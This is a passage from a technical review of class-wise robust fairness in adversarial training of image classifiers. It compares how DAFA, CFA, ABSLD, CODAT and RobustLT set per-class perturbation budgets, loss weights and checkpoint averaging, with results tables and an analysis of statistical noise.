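On CIFAR-10, DAFA raises worst-class robust accuracy by 9.2 points over TRADES and lowers average robust accuracy by less than one point. Average clean accuracy barely changes (81.6% for DAFA, 82.0% for TRADES), and worst-class clean accuracy rises by about two points to 67.9%. FRL and WAT have higher worst-class clean accuracy, at 71.3% and 68.9%.

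DAFA and WAT are close on the worst class. DAFA leads by only 1.7 points, and each method's results vary by more than a point across 15 checkpoints from three runs. The difference in their averages is clearer, with WAT about two points below DAFA.

Using the schedule from each method's own paper leaves the order for the worst class unchanged on CIFAR-10. FRL reaches 25.8%, CFA 27.6% and WAT 28.6%. CFA's average rises to 50.8%, above DAFA's 49.1%, but CFA uses weight averaging and DAFA in this comparison does not. (BAT, which also appears in these comparisons, is behind plain TRADES on the worst class.)

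Lee and colleagues ran the components of CFA and DAFA on CFA's schedule to separate the effect of the class-specific settings from that of checkpoint averaging. CFA uses selective averaging, which skips checkpoints that do badly on the worst class.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | No averaging | Ordinary averaging | Selective averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.9% / 20.4% | 50.6% / 22.2% | not reported |
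| CFA's budgets and regularization | 49.8% / 22.6% | 51.0% / 23.2% | 50.8% / 27.6% |
| DAFA | 48.4% / 29.7% | 50.6% / 30.0% | 50.1% / 30.5% |

With ordinary averaging, DAFA has the same average robust accuracy as TRADES, and its worst class is 7.8 points better, though its average clean accuracy is 0.8 points lower. This is probably the paper's best result, because both networks use the same averaging and the worst-class figures vary by less than half a point.

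CFA's results here differ from those in its own paper. Its budgets and regularization raise worst-class accuracy by only one point over averaged TRADES, and selective averaging adds another 4.5 points. DAFA gains almost nothing from selective averaging, perhaps because its worst-class accuracy is already well above the 20% threshold below which selective averaging rejects a checkpoint.

The gains on the other two datasets are smaller. On CIFAR-100, DAFA raises worst-class accuracy from 1.3% to 2.3%, which is one more test image classified correctly. On STL-10, where each class has 800 test images, worst-class accuracy rises by 3.0 points, or about 24 images, and average accuracy falls by 1.4 points. With ordinary weight averaging on CFA's schedule, TRADES has an average accuracy of 31.8% and a worst-class accuracy of 7.0% on STL-10, compared with 30.5% and 11.0% for DAFA.

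Lee and colleagues summarize each comparison with a score called ρ, which they take from Li and Liu. It is the relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus the relative loss in average accuracy. On CIFAR-10, DAFA's worst class improves by 43% of its original value and its average falls by 1.5%, for a score of 0.42. On CIFAR-100, the score is 0.73, DAFA's highest, because one extra image is a 75% improvement on 1.3%. A high ρ therefore means little when the worst class starts near zero. (The formula in the DAFA paper has the wrong sign on its second term, but the scores in its tables follow Li and Liu's version.)

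DAFA's advantage on CIFAR-10 persists in other networks trained with TRADES. With a WideResNet-28, worst-class robust accuracy rises from 26.2% to 34.2%, while the average falls from 54.0% to 53.0%. With a ResNet-18 and β set to 1, 3, 6 or 9, worst-class robust accuracy rises by 4.6 to 9.2 points and the average falls by at most one point. Adding DAFA to adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training, raises worst-class accuracy from 20.7% to 28.3%. With PGD training, however, DAFA's budgets make the worst class less robust.

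### How far to move the weights

The scale λ decides how much weight moves between classes, and λ = 0 is ordinary TRADES. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found:

| λ | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% | 65.7% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| 0.5 | 82.1% | 69.1% | 49.5% | 26.1% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 67.9% | 49.1% | 30.5% |
| 1.5 | 80.9% | 64.5% | 48.4% | 32.0% |
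| 2 | 79.8% | 62.2% | 47.4% | 29.3% |

The first increase in λ, to 0.5, raises the worst class's robust accuracy by 4.8 points and its clean accuracy by 3.4 points, while changing both averages by 0.3 points or less. Larger increases reduce average accuracy more, and at λ = 2 the worst class loses some of its robustness again.

One likely reason is that a different class becomes the worst. In the three-class example, doubling λ would cut dog's weight from 0.745 to 0.49. Its budget would fall from 6.0/255 to 3.9/255, and its clean loss would count about half as much as in ordinary TRADES. Dog would then become the worst class, much as the near neighbour did in the bell-curve example.

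Lee and colleagues use λ = 1 for CIFAR-10, even though 1.5 gives a better worst-class result. They use 1.5 for CIFAR-100 and STL-10 because the hard classes in those datasets start from very low accuracy.

### Is similarity responsible for the gain?

DAFA outperforms FRL, CFA and WAT, but it differs from them in other ways besides using similarity, so its better results do not show that similarity is the reason. Most of its gain on CIFAR-10 also comes from the loss weights, with a smaller part from the budgets. A direct test would give the hard classes the same extra weight but take it equally from all the easier classes. If taking weight from dogs is the right way to protect cats, that version should do worse than DAFA.

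Lee and colleagues tried two variations on the similarity measure. The first uses the easy class's confusions instead of the hard class's, so the transfer from dog to cat depends on how often the network classifies dogs as cats. Worst-class robust accuracy was 30.2%, almost the same as before. This is unsurprising, because networks tend to confuse similar classes in both directions.

The second variation, which is more informative, replaces the predicted probabilities with the cosine similarity between the classes' average internal representations. It reached 29.6% for the worst class and 48.9% on average. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the framework works with various kinds of similarity, but they also note that these similarities vary little between classes. If so, this version takes nearly equal amounts from every easier class, which is close to the missing test, and it scores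 only about one point lower than the original. Similarity may therefore matter less for deciding which classes to take from than the argument from boundaries implies, though it could still help identify the hard classes.

Confusions between classes can also guide training without class-specific budgets. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) derives a bound on the worst class's robust error and adds a penalty on the spectral norm of the *robust confusion matrix*, the table of how often attacked images of each class receive each label. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so the penalty acts on the whole pattern of confusions at once.

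## The case for one budget for all classes

A penalty on the confusion matrix needs no class-specific budgets. Several other methods also train every class at 8/255, and they reduce the differences between classes through loss weights, labels or the choice of checkpoints. The rationale is that the budget describes the attacker, and an attacker who can change a truck's pixels by 8 levels can do the same to a cat's.

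A common budget also keeps robust accuracy comparable across classes during training. If the budget is 6/255 for cats and 10/255 for trucks, a training robust accuracy of 50% is measured against smaller perturbations for cats than for trucks, yet CFA's rule uses these accuracies to set the next budgets.

However, the test budget describes the attacker, and the training budget is only a means of doing well against that attacker. The case for a common training budget therefore depends on how well methods with a common budget perform, and on how much of the gain in CFA and DAFA comes from varying the budget by class.

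### Sharper labels for hard classes

Anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD), which Zhao and colleagues first presented at NeurIPS and extended in 2025, changes the labels. It uses soft labels, which give the correct class a probability below 100%, as in label smoothing. In a preliminary experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with labels that gave the correct class 80%, and another with 95% for hard classes and 65% for easy ones. Under PGD, robust accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average barely changed (52.1% and 52.4%).

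The full method takes its soft labels from a teacher, a larger network that is already robust. The smaller network, or student, is trained to match the teacher's predicted probabilities, a technique called knowledge distillation. ABSLD gives each class a temperature τ, which makes the teacher's probabilities sharper or flatter by raising them to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to 1. For example, if the teacher's prediction for a cat image is 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% ship, the label becomes 78% cat, 20% dog and 2% ship at τ = 0.5, and 47% cat, 33% dog and 19% ship at τ = 2.

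All temperatures start at 1, and after each epoch the method updates them:

$$\tau_k \leftarrow \tau_k - 0.1\cdot\frac{R_k - \bar R}{\max_j |R_j - \bar R|}$$

$R_k$ is the student's loss on attacked training images of class $k$, and $\bar R$ is the average over classes. Each class has a temperature between 0.5 and 5 that controls how sharp its labels are, and clean images have a separate set of temperatures. The temperature of the class whose loss is furthest from the average changes by 0.1, and the others change by less. Classes with a high loss get sharper labels, which train the student more strongly to classify those classes correctly. The perturbation budget is 8/255 throughout.

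### Training for the worst mix of classes

Class optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT), which Zhi and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the loss weights. It treats the weights as the class mix that the network will face and trains against the worst mix within a limit:

$$\min_\theta \max_p \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k R_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{(p_k - 1/K)^2}{1/K} \le \eta$$

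$K$ is the number of classes, $p_k$ is the share of class $k$, and $R_k$ is its loss under attack at the common budget. The limit η says how far the mix can depart from equal shares. Zhi and colleagues solve the inner problem exactly. With $s$ for the standard deviation of the class losses, the worst mix is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{K}\Big(1 + \sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{R_k - \bar R}{s}\Big)$$

Substituting this back turns the training loss into $\bar R + \sqrt{\eta}\,s$, the average loss plus a penalty on the spread between classes. There is no separate rule for updating weights.

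We can estimate the weights by using the robust errors of Xu and colleagues' PGD-trained network in place of the losses. With η = 0.3, the value for ResNet-18, cats count 1.96 times as much as in ordinary training and automobiles 0.26 times. With η = 0.8, the value for the larger WideResNet-34-10, cats count 2.57 times as much and automobiles have a weight of about −0.2. A negative weight would train the network to do worse on automobiles. The formula is correct only when all the shares are positive, a condition the paper's theorem omits.

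The guarantee also covers fewer class mixes than "worst mix" suggests. Zhi and colleagues calculate that a mix containing a single class would need η = 9 on CIFAR-10. At η = 0.3, one class can make up at most about 26% of the mix if the others share the rest equally. The theory therefore does not cover an attacker who sends only cat images, which is the kind of attack where worst-class accuracy matters most.

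Training with a shared budget can also be adjusted for individual images rather than whole classes. In *Fairness is essential for robustness*, Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025) look for images with a high loss and increase their variety through data augmentation. They report that this improves average robustness by 2.13% and worst-class robustness by 4.50% for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

### Results against CFA and DAFA

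Zhao and colleagues compared ABSLD with both methods under AutoAttack at 8/255. The table gives average robust accuracy, then the accuracy of the worst class on CIFAR-10 or the worst tenth of classes on CIFAR-100. "Plain distillation" is RSLAD, which ABSLD builds on.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
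| TRADES | 48.2% / 25.9% | 46.3% / 22.1% | 23.6% / 3.2% | 24.4% / 3.2% |
| CFA | 50.4% / 26.7% | 50.7% / 23.9% | 25.8% / 4.9% | 23.8% / 3.2% |
| DAFA | 48.1% / 29.0% | 45.4% / 28.0% | 25.2% / 4.0% | 21.8% / 2.3% |
| Plain distillation | 51.3% / 25.5% | 50.7% / 23.9% | 26.5% / 3.7% | 26.3% / 3.3% |
| ABSLD | 50.3% / 31.0% | 48.7% / 30.3% | 25.4% / 5.6% | 24.6% / 6.7% |

ABSLD has the best worst-class result in every column. (CFA's entry for MobileNet-v2 on CIFAR-10 may be a copying error. It nearly duplicates the entry for plain distillation, and its average is two points higher than CFA's average under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is normally the easier test. CFA's worst class scored 23.2% under that attack, so the ranking would not change.)

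The comparison with CFA and DAFA favors ABSLD, because ABSLD learns from a WideResNet-34-10 teacher and trains for 300 epochs. Compared with plain distillation, which also uses a teacher, ABSLD's class temperatures raise worst-class accuracy on the ResNet-18 by 5.5 points and lower average accuracy by one point. Without a teacher, applying the same idea to ordinary label smoothing raises worst-class accuracy from 18.0% to 25.7%, which is still below CFA's 26.7% and DAFA's 29.0%.

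Labels also helped the worst class more than loss weights did in this setting. Zhao and colleagues tested Fair-RSLAD, which is plain distillation with each class weighted by how few attack steps it withstands. Its worst class reached 25.4%, no better than with plain distillation.

CODAT's results don't include figures for CFA or DAFA. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Zhi and colleagues report that CODAT reaches 46.6% average and 32.3% worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.0% and 18.8% for PGD training and 49.5% and 24.5% for TRADES. With a WideResNet-34-10, CODAT reaches 50.2% and 33.4%, while TRADES reaches 52.2% and 27.7%. Under a 100-step PGD attack, CODAT with the ResNet-18 did better than the competing fairness methods on almost every class except automobiles, as expected from that class's low weight.

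WAT, the worst-class method of Li and Liu, allows a rough comparison of CODAT with DAFA and CFA, because all three groups ran it on a ResNet-18. CODAT's worst-class accuracy is 1.4 points above WAT's. In the runs by Zhao and colleagues, DAFA is 0.5 points below WAT and CFA is 2.8 points below. In the runs by Lee and colleagues, which used a shared schedule, DAFA is 1.7 points above WAT and CFA is 1.8 points below. So CODAT probably protects the worst class better than CFA and about as well as DAFA, though CFA has the higher average accuracy.

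These methods perform at least as well as CFA and DAFA with one budget for all classes. This doesn't show that a common budget is better, because the methods also differ in their labels, weights and training schedules. Measuring the effect of the budgets requires experiments that change nothing else.

### What the budgets contribute to CFA and DAFA

Both papers include such experiments. CFA gives hard classes smaller budgets and weaker regularization, while DAFA gives them larger budgets and more loss weight. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for each component, measured under AutoAttack for CFA and adaptive auto attack for DAFA. None of these runs uses weight averaging.

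| Component added | Baseline | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA's budgets | PGD training | 46.7% → 47.6% | 20.1% → 22.8% |
| CFA's budgets | TRADES | 48.3% → 48.4% | 21.7% → 22.5% |
| CFA's regularization | TRADES | 48.3% → 48.9% | 21.7% → 23.5% |
| CFA's budgets and regularization | TRADES | 48.3% → 49.2% | 21.7% → 23.8% |
| DAFA's budgets | TRADES | 49.8% → 49.5% | 21.3% → 23.6% |
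| DAFA's loss weights | TRADES | 49.8% → 49.4% | 21.3% → 28.1% |
| DAFA's budgets and loss weights | TRADES | 49.8% → 49.1% | 21.3% → 30.5% |
| DAFA's budgets | PGD training | 48.7% → 48.9% | 18.3% → 15.2% |
| DAFA's loss weights | PGD training | 48.7% → 48.5% | 18.3% → 25.5% |
| DAFA's budgets and loss weights | PGD training | 48.7% → 48.0% | 18.3% → 21.8% |

With TRADES, CFA's budgets add 0.8 points for the worst class when used alone, but only 0.3 points when combined with its class-specific regularization. DAFA's budgets add 2.3 points, about a quarter of its total gain, while its loss weights alone add 6.8 points.

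DAFA without its class-specific budgets uses one budget for all classes, and it performs well. In the shared-schedule comparison by Lee and colleagues, it scores 49.4% on average, higher than FRL, CFA and WAT. On the worst class it scores 28.1%, above FRL (26.5%) and CFA (27.0%) and slightly below WAT (28.8%).

With PGD training, DAFA's budgets lower the worst class's robust accuracy by 3.0 points when used alone and by 3.6 points when added to DAFA's loss weights. When used alone, they also lower that class's clean accuracy from 64.6% to 54.9%. CFA's budgets, which are adjusted in the opposite direction, produce their largest gain, 2.7 points, with PGD training.

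Much of CFA's gain comes from selective averaging, which excludes checkpoints that do badly on the worst class from the averaged network. When Wei and colleagues used selective averaging without any class-specific settings, worst-class accuracy rose from 20.1% to 23.1% with PGD training and from 21.7% to 25.1% with TRADES. The complete method reaches 24.4% and 26.5%, so beyond selective averaging, class-specific budgets add 1.3 points with PGD training, and class-specific budgets and regularization together add 1.4 points with TRADES.

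Averaging matters even more in the rerun by Lee and colleagues. CFA raised worst-class accuracy from 20.4% to 27.6%, and 4.5 of those 7.2 points came from replacing ordinary averaging with selective averaging. The switch also lowered average clean accuracy from 81.7% to 79.8%. Lee and colleagues did not try selective averaging with plain TRADES, so it is unclear how much of the 4.5-point gain it would produce without the rest of CFA.

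The pattern is different on STL-10, where CFA's budgets and regularization raised worst-class accuracy from 5.5% to 6.8%. Adding ordinary averaging raised it to 7.6%, and selective averaging raised it to 7.7%, so selecting checkpoints made almost no difference. TRADES with ordinary averaging alone reached 7.0%, so the budgets and regularization improved on averaging by itself.

### How much of the difference could be noise

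Many of these effects are only one to three points, and worst-class accuracy is a noisy measure. A class in the CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images. If a network's true accuracy on such a class is $p$, the standard error from the choice of $n$ test images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{1000}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

It would be about 1.8 points for the difference between two networks tested on separate sets of images. The 0.8 points that CFA's budgets add to TRADES amount to eight images.

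The formula for separate test sets somewhat overstates the noise, because researchers test both networks on the same images. Only the images on which the networks disagree affect the comparison. Suppose one network gets 213 of 1,000 cats right and another gets 236, with 37 cats right only under the first and 60 only under the second. The standard error of the difference is then roughly the square root of 60 + 37, or about 10 images. The gain is 2.3 points with a standard error of 1.0, compared with 1.9 under the formula for separate test sets. The results tables list only accuracies, so readers can't do this calculation for the real networks.

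Results also vary between training runs, because different random seeds produce different networks. In the main comparison by Wei and colleagues, worst-class accuracy over five runs had a standard deviation of 1.3 points for PGD training and 0.5 for TRADES. If the component tests also used five runs with a similar spread, the 2.7-point gain from CFA's budgets under PGD training is about three standard errors, and the 0.8-point gain under TRADES is about two and a half. A similar estimate based on three seeds puts DAFA's 2.3-point gain at just under three standard errors.

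These gains are therefore probably real, at least on this test set. Running more seeds can't remove the sampling error, because every run is tested on the same 1,000 cat images.

Reported standard deviations can also mislead. In the rerun of CFA, the worst-class accuracy is 27.6% with a standard deviation of 0.04 points, which is less than the change from a single test image. Different seeds are unlikely to agree this closely, so the standard deviation more likely comes from neighbouring checkpoints of one averaged network, which are almost identical.

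The choice of checkpoint can matter more than any of this. Wei and colleagues choose it by the sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues use an equivalent rule. Since worst-class accuracy fluctuates far more than the average, this mostly selects checkpoints with high worst-class scores. If those scores varied around a steady level with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 independent checkpoints would beat that level by 3.7 points on average. Actual checkpoints are not independent, and some are better than others, so the inflation is smaller. It should also be largest for methods without averaging, whose scores fluctuate most. This makes CFA's lead over unaveraged baselines look smaller than it would otherwise.

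Lee and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by averaging over the last five epochs of three runs. For FRL, a competing method, they report the results with the highest worst-class accuracy, which favours FRL.

Measured worst-class accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the minimum of several noisy test scores. If two classes both have a true accuracy of 20%, the lower of their test scores will average about 19.3%. With four such classes, the lowest will average about 18.7%. A method that gives the hard classes similar accuracy therefore looks slightly worse than it is.

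CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so the standard error at an accuracy of 2% is 1.4 points. DAFA's gain of one image on this dataset is therefore very weak evidence of improvement, and CODAT's increase from 1% with PGD training to 2% is also a single image.

Grouping classes reduces the noise. The worst tenth of CIFAR-100 classes has 1,000 test images, so at 5% accuracy the standard error is 0.7 points. ABSLD's lead over CFA with ResNet-18 (5.6% against 4.9%) is within the noise, but its lead with MobileNet-v2 (6.7% against 3.2%) probably isn't. Wei and colleagues used the worst fifth of classes on Tiny-ImageNet, with 2,000 test images and a test budget of 4/255. CFA scored 5.5% on these classes, against 4.1% for TRADES with ordinary averaging.

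Tuning may also have inflated CODAT's reported results. Zhi and colleagues trained CODAT with twenty values of η from 0.1 to 2.0, compared average and worst-class accuracy under two attacks, and chose 0.3 for the ResNet-18. If they made that comparison on the test images, part of CODAT's 1.4-point lead over WAT could come from choosing a value that scored well on those images by chance.

### Do budgets add to the other settings?

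Supporters of class-specific budgets can accept that loss weights and averaging do more and still want the extra points. With TRADES, DAFA's budgets and loss weights seem to add up almost exactly. On the ResNet-18, the separate gains of 2.3 and 6.8 points make 9.1, and the combination gains 9.2. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on two other networks:

| Network, trained with TRADES | Neither | Budgets only | Loss weights only | Both |
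|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.3% | 23.6% | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 21.5% | 23.7% | 28.5% | 30.9% |
| WideResNet-28 | 26.2% | 28.8% | 30.3% | 34.2% |

On the WideResNet-28, adding budgets to the loss weights gains 3.9 points, more than budgets gain alone. The three rows share a test set and two of the networks are very similar, so the rows are not fully independent evidence. But their results are consistent with the eight paired comparisons from Xu and colleagues, in which adding larger budgets to FRL's loss weights reduced the worst-class robust error every time.

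Zhao and colleagues provide more support, which is notable because ABSLD doesn't need class-specific budgets. They added loss weights to it and then larger budgets for hard classes, and tested the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

| Training | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ABSLD | 50.3% | 31.0% |
| ABSLD with loss weights | 50.0% | 31.8% |
| ABSLD with loss weights and class budgets | 49.2% | 35.0% |

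Class-specific budgets raise accuracy on the worst class by 3.2 points and lower average accuracy by 0.8. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the gain for the worst class is 3.1 points. The best result for the worst class therefore comes from a version without a common budget. The budgets also have a larger effect than loss weights here, whereas in DAFA the loss weights have the larger effect.

This is the best evidence against keeping one budget, but it doesn't show that the budgets need to differ. Zhao and colleagues let a class's budget rise to 16/255 but fall only to 7.84/255, so their rule strengthens the training attack overall and barely weakens it for any class. They don't report a run that trains every class at the same higher average budget, which would separate the effect of a larger budget from the effect of different budgets. DAFA is less open to this objection because its rule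 moves budget between classes while keeping the total the same.

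## Why opposite rules both report gains

CFA and DAFA move the budgets of hard classes in opposite directions, and both report gains. If only the budget for one hard class, such as cats, changed, then raising it slightly and lowering it slightly could not both protect cats better, unless 8/255 happened to be worse than the values on either side of it. So unless one gain is noise, something else must differ between the experiments. The most likely candidates are the budgets of the other classes, the training loss, and the stage of training at which researchers test the network.

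### Raising all budgets or widening the gaps

Wei and colleagues argue against large budgets from a sweep that raised all ten classes' budgets together. The Gaussian argument behind DAFA concerns the gap between two classes' budgets, and it predicts no change when both rise equally. Hard classes could therefore do worse as the shared budget grows and still do better when their own budget exceeds those of neighbouring classes.

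A more recent model, from *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), includes both effects. The paper studies data in which some classes have far fewer training images than others, and its method, RobustLT, gives these rare classes larger budgets. The model has two classes, and each input has sturdy features, which the attacker cannot flip, and fragile features, which the attacker can. If both training budgets are large enough to flip the fragile features but not the sturdy ones, training moves weight to the sturdy features and both classes become more robust. The gap between the two budgets then determines where the boundary lies.

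With a single feature, centres at μ and −μ, and variance σ², the two classes have equal errors when

$$(\mu-\varepsilon_{\text{common}})^2 - (\mu-\varepsilon_{\text{rare}})^2 = 2\sigma^2 \log K$$

where $K$ is the number of common-class images for each rare-class image. Take μ = 2, σ = 1 and $K$ = 2. If both classes train at a budget of 0.4, the best boundary lies 0.22 from the midpoint, on the rare class's side. At a test budget of 0.4, the robust error is then 8.3% for the rare class and 3.5% for the common one. Raising only the rare class's training budget to about 0.92 moves the boundary to the midpoint, and both errors become 5.5%.

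This reconciles the two findings, but the two rules still conflict. CFA gives cats a smaller budget than automobiles rather than lowering all budgets together, and by the boundary argument this should make cats less robust. In trials of CFA's constant λ₁, which mostly shifts all budgets up or down together, every value that Wei and colleagues tried helped. The gain therefore seems to come from the gaps between classes, which run in the opposite direction from those the boundary argument recommends.

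### Larger budgets backfire with PGD training

The training loss explains more of why opposite rules both report gains. DAFA's budgets raise the worst class's robust accuracy with TRADES but lower it with PGD training. Average robust accuracy barely changes under PGD training, so the other classes together must have gained about as much as the worst class lost.

Dividing a class's robust accuracy by its clean accuracy gives the share of correct predictions that remain correct under attack. The table shows this share for DAFA's budgets without its loss weights, on the three networks for which Lee and colleagues report both accuracies. The class with the lowest clean accuracy may not be the one with the lowest robust accuracy, though both are probably "cat".

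| Training and network | Clean, worst class | Robust, worst class | Share surviving the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, ResNet-18 | 64.6% → 54.9% | 18.3% → 15.2% | 28% → 28% |
| TRADES, PreActResNet-18 | 66.4% → 66.7% | 21.5% → 23.7% | 32% → 35% |
| TRADES, WideResNet-28 | 72.0% → 71.8% | 26.2% → 28.8% | 36% → 40% |

With TRADES, the larger budget makes correct predictions more stable and barely reduces clean accuracy. With PGD training, predictions become no more stable, and nearly all of the lost robustness comes from images that the network now misclassifies even without an attack.

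Lee and colleagues suggest that this happens because PGD training leaves out clean images. The network trains on cat images only after the attack has moved them, and a large budget can move them some distance from the clean ones. The network can then assign the region around the clean cats to a third class.

In a made-up example, clean cats are centred at 0 on a line, dogs at 3 and frogs at −3, all with the same spread. The attack pushes every cat towards the dogs and every frog 1 unit towards the cats, which moves the frogs' centre to −2.

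- With a budget of 1, the network sees cats at 1. The boundary between frogs and cats lies halfway between −2 and 1, at −0.5.
- With a budget of 1.5, the network sees cats at 1.5, and the boundary moves to −0.25.

The larger budget has brought the frogs' region closer to the clean cats, and more of them will land in it. If there were no frogs, the network could label everything on that side "cat" and nothing would go wrong. TRADES has some protection even with frogs present, because its clean loss also trains on the cats at 0. (The example exaggerates the problem. Once the frog boundary came close, the attack would start pushing cats that way instead, and the network would see cats there too.)

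To check this account, Lee and colleagues repeated their two-class experiment on birds and cats with PGD training. The class with the larger training budget again did better on clean and attacked images. They conclude that their theory covers TRADES and two-class PGD training, but not PGD training with many classes.

With adversarial vertex mixup (AVmixup), a method from 2020, DAFA's budgets raised the worst class's robust accuracy by about two points instead of lowering it by three. AVmixup replaces each attacked image with a random point between it and the clean image $x$, given by $x + \alpha\delta$, where δ is the full perturbation and α is between 0 and 1. The training images then again cover the area around the clean ones. The version used with DAFA keeps each image's original label.

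Both results fit the third-class account, but they also fit a simpler one, in which a large budget makes a hard class too difficult to learn. Telling birds from cats is much easier than telling ten classes apart, so a two-class network may withstand attacks that a ten-class network cannot. AVmixup also weakens the attack. If α is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average perturbation is half the full one. Lee and colleagues don't report whether the newly misclassified clean cat images are labeled as frogs or dogs, which would help distinguish the two accounts.

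The repair also doesn't produce a better network than plain PGD training. With AVmixup and DAFA's budgets, robust accuracy is 16.4% for the worst class and 41.8% on average, compared with 18.3% and 48.7% for plain PGD training.

Ahn's CIFAR-100 experiments, all at a base budget of 8/255, provide some independent evidence that clean images matter. The worst class had a clean accuracy of 1% with PGD training, 11% with TRADES and 12% with PGD training plus AVmixup. Adding CFA raised the PGD figure to 7% but lowered the TRADES figure to 6%. This would be expected if hard classes need weaker attacks mainly when training leaves out clean images. However, these changes amount to only six test images for PGD and five for TRADES.

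### How much does overfitting explain?

Wei and colleagues attribute FRL's gains to larger budgets reducing robust overfitting late in training. Such overfitting could plausibly affect hard classes most. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) traces robust overfitting to features that several classes share. Early in training, the network learns both shared features and features specific to one class, and both kinds help on test images. But a feature that cats share with dogs also raises the "dog" score of a cat image. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on shared features, which makes it less robust on test images. If this is right, classes that closely resemble others would probably lose the most robustness. A larger budget for those classes would keep their training loss higher and could delay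 the shift away from shared features.

Ahn reports an apparently extreme case in which a PGD network trained at 1/255 ended with over 80% robust accuracy on training images of foxes and 0% on test images. Part of that gap probably comes from a stronger test attack rather than overfitting, because the test attack used 8/255 and the training accuracy was presumably measured at 1/255.

The CFA paper's results at the best and last checkpoints allow a more direct test. From the best checkpoint to the last, worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 2.3 points for FRL, 3.2 for TRADES, 4.6 for PGD training and 5.0 for TRADES with CFA. So FRL's worst class seems to overfit less. But FRL's lead over TRADES was 3.7 points at the best checkpoint and 4.6 at the last, so reduced overfitting accounts for only about a fifth of the final lead. With weight averaging, the lead grew from 1.4 to 3.8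 points, so the share is closer to two thirds. FRL changes loss weights as well as budgets, so neither estimate isolates the effect of budgets.

Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for DAFA. Lee and colleagues train for 110 epochs, cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105, and average the results of the last five epochs. Those epochs fall within the period when the networks in CFA's sweep were most robust, long before the late stage at which large budgets helped every class. DAFA's larger budgets still improved the worst class with TRADES. They hurt it with PGD training, which is consistent with the sweep, which also used PGD training.

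### The four cases

The table shows the budget-only tests of both methods on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the worst class's robust accuracy before and after the change.

| Training | Larger budgets for hard classes (DAFA) | Smaller budgets for hard classes (CFA) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 18.3% → 15.2% (−3.0) | 20.1% → 22.8% (+2.7) |
| TRADES | 21.3% → 23.6% (+2.3) | 21.7% → 22.5% (+0.8) |

The two columns come from papers that use different attacks, training schedules and checkpoint rules, so the signs of the numbers are easier to compare than their sizes. Both methods also change the budgets of the other classes.

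With PGD training, larger budgets hurt the worst class and smaller ones help it. The two methods conflict only with TRADES, where larger and smaller budgets both show a gain, though the gain from smaller ones is just 0.8 points. The simplest reading is that hard classes do better with smaller budgets under PGD training and with larger ones under TRADES. FRL also fits this pattern, because its boundary loss is the TRADES penalty.

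If CFA's small gain with TRADES is real, it may come from changes to the budgets of classes other than cats. For example, CFA with PGD training also cut the budget for dogs. If it does the same with TRADES, the boundary between cats and dogs moves less than it would if CFA cut only the budget for cats.

### Both rules in one experiment

The RobustLT paper comes closest to a direct comparison among recent work. Zhang and colleagues ran CFA, DAFA and their own method on the same data, with the same network (WideResNet-28-10) and the same 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. PGD training was one of their base methods.

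RobustLT sets the budget of class $y$ to

$$\varepsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon + \alpha\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\text{average of } \sqrt{\log K}}$$

$K_y$ is the size of the most common class divided by the size of class $y$. The average is over training images, so the average budget stays at ε. α (unrelated to AVmixup's α) controls how unequal the budgets are. In one version of CIFAR-10, the most common class has 50 times as many images as the rarest. If class sizes shrink exponentially in between, α = 0.5 gives the most common class a budget of 4/255 and the rarest about 16/255.

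The table shows robust accuracy on the rarest 80% of classes when each method is added to PGD training. UDR is a general method that does not set budgets by class. Both datasets are long-tailed versions of the originals, and the Tiny-ImageNet one has only 20 classes.

| Added to PGD training | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.3% | 14.0% |
| UDR | 15.0% | 14.1% |
| CFA | 15.4% | 12.4% |
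| DAFA | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| RobustLT | 16.3% | 14.7% |

On CIFAR-100, CFA and DAFA each add about two points when tested in the same setup against the same attack. Differences in attacks and schedules between papers therefore can't fully explain why gains are reported for opposite rules. But UDR adds 1.7 points without class-specific budgets, which suggests that much of the improvement has little to do with them. CFA and DAFA also change more than the budgets. On Tiny-ImageNet, CFA loses 1.6 points, while DAFA and RobustLT gain less than one point, which is about the variation between runs.

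RobustLT's gains with PGD training may be compatible with the harm that DAFA's larger budgets did there, because rare classes and hard classes have different problems. Lee and colleagues point out that networks trained on long-tailed data are biased towards the common classes, whereas networks trained on balanced data confuse a hard class with similar ones. A larger budget that makes up for a shortage of images may not help a class that has plenty of images but resembles other classes. RobustLT's formula can't be applied to ordinary CIFAR-10, because $K_y$ is 1 for every class there.

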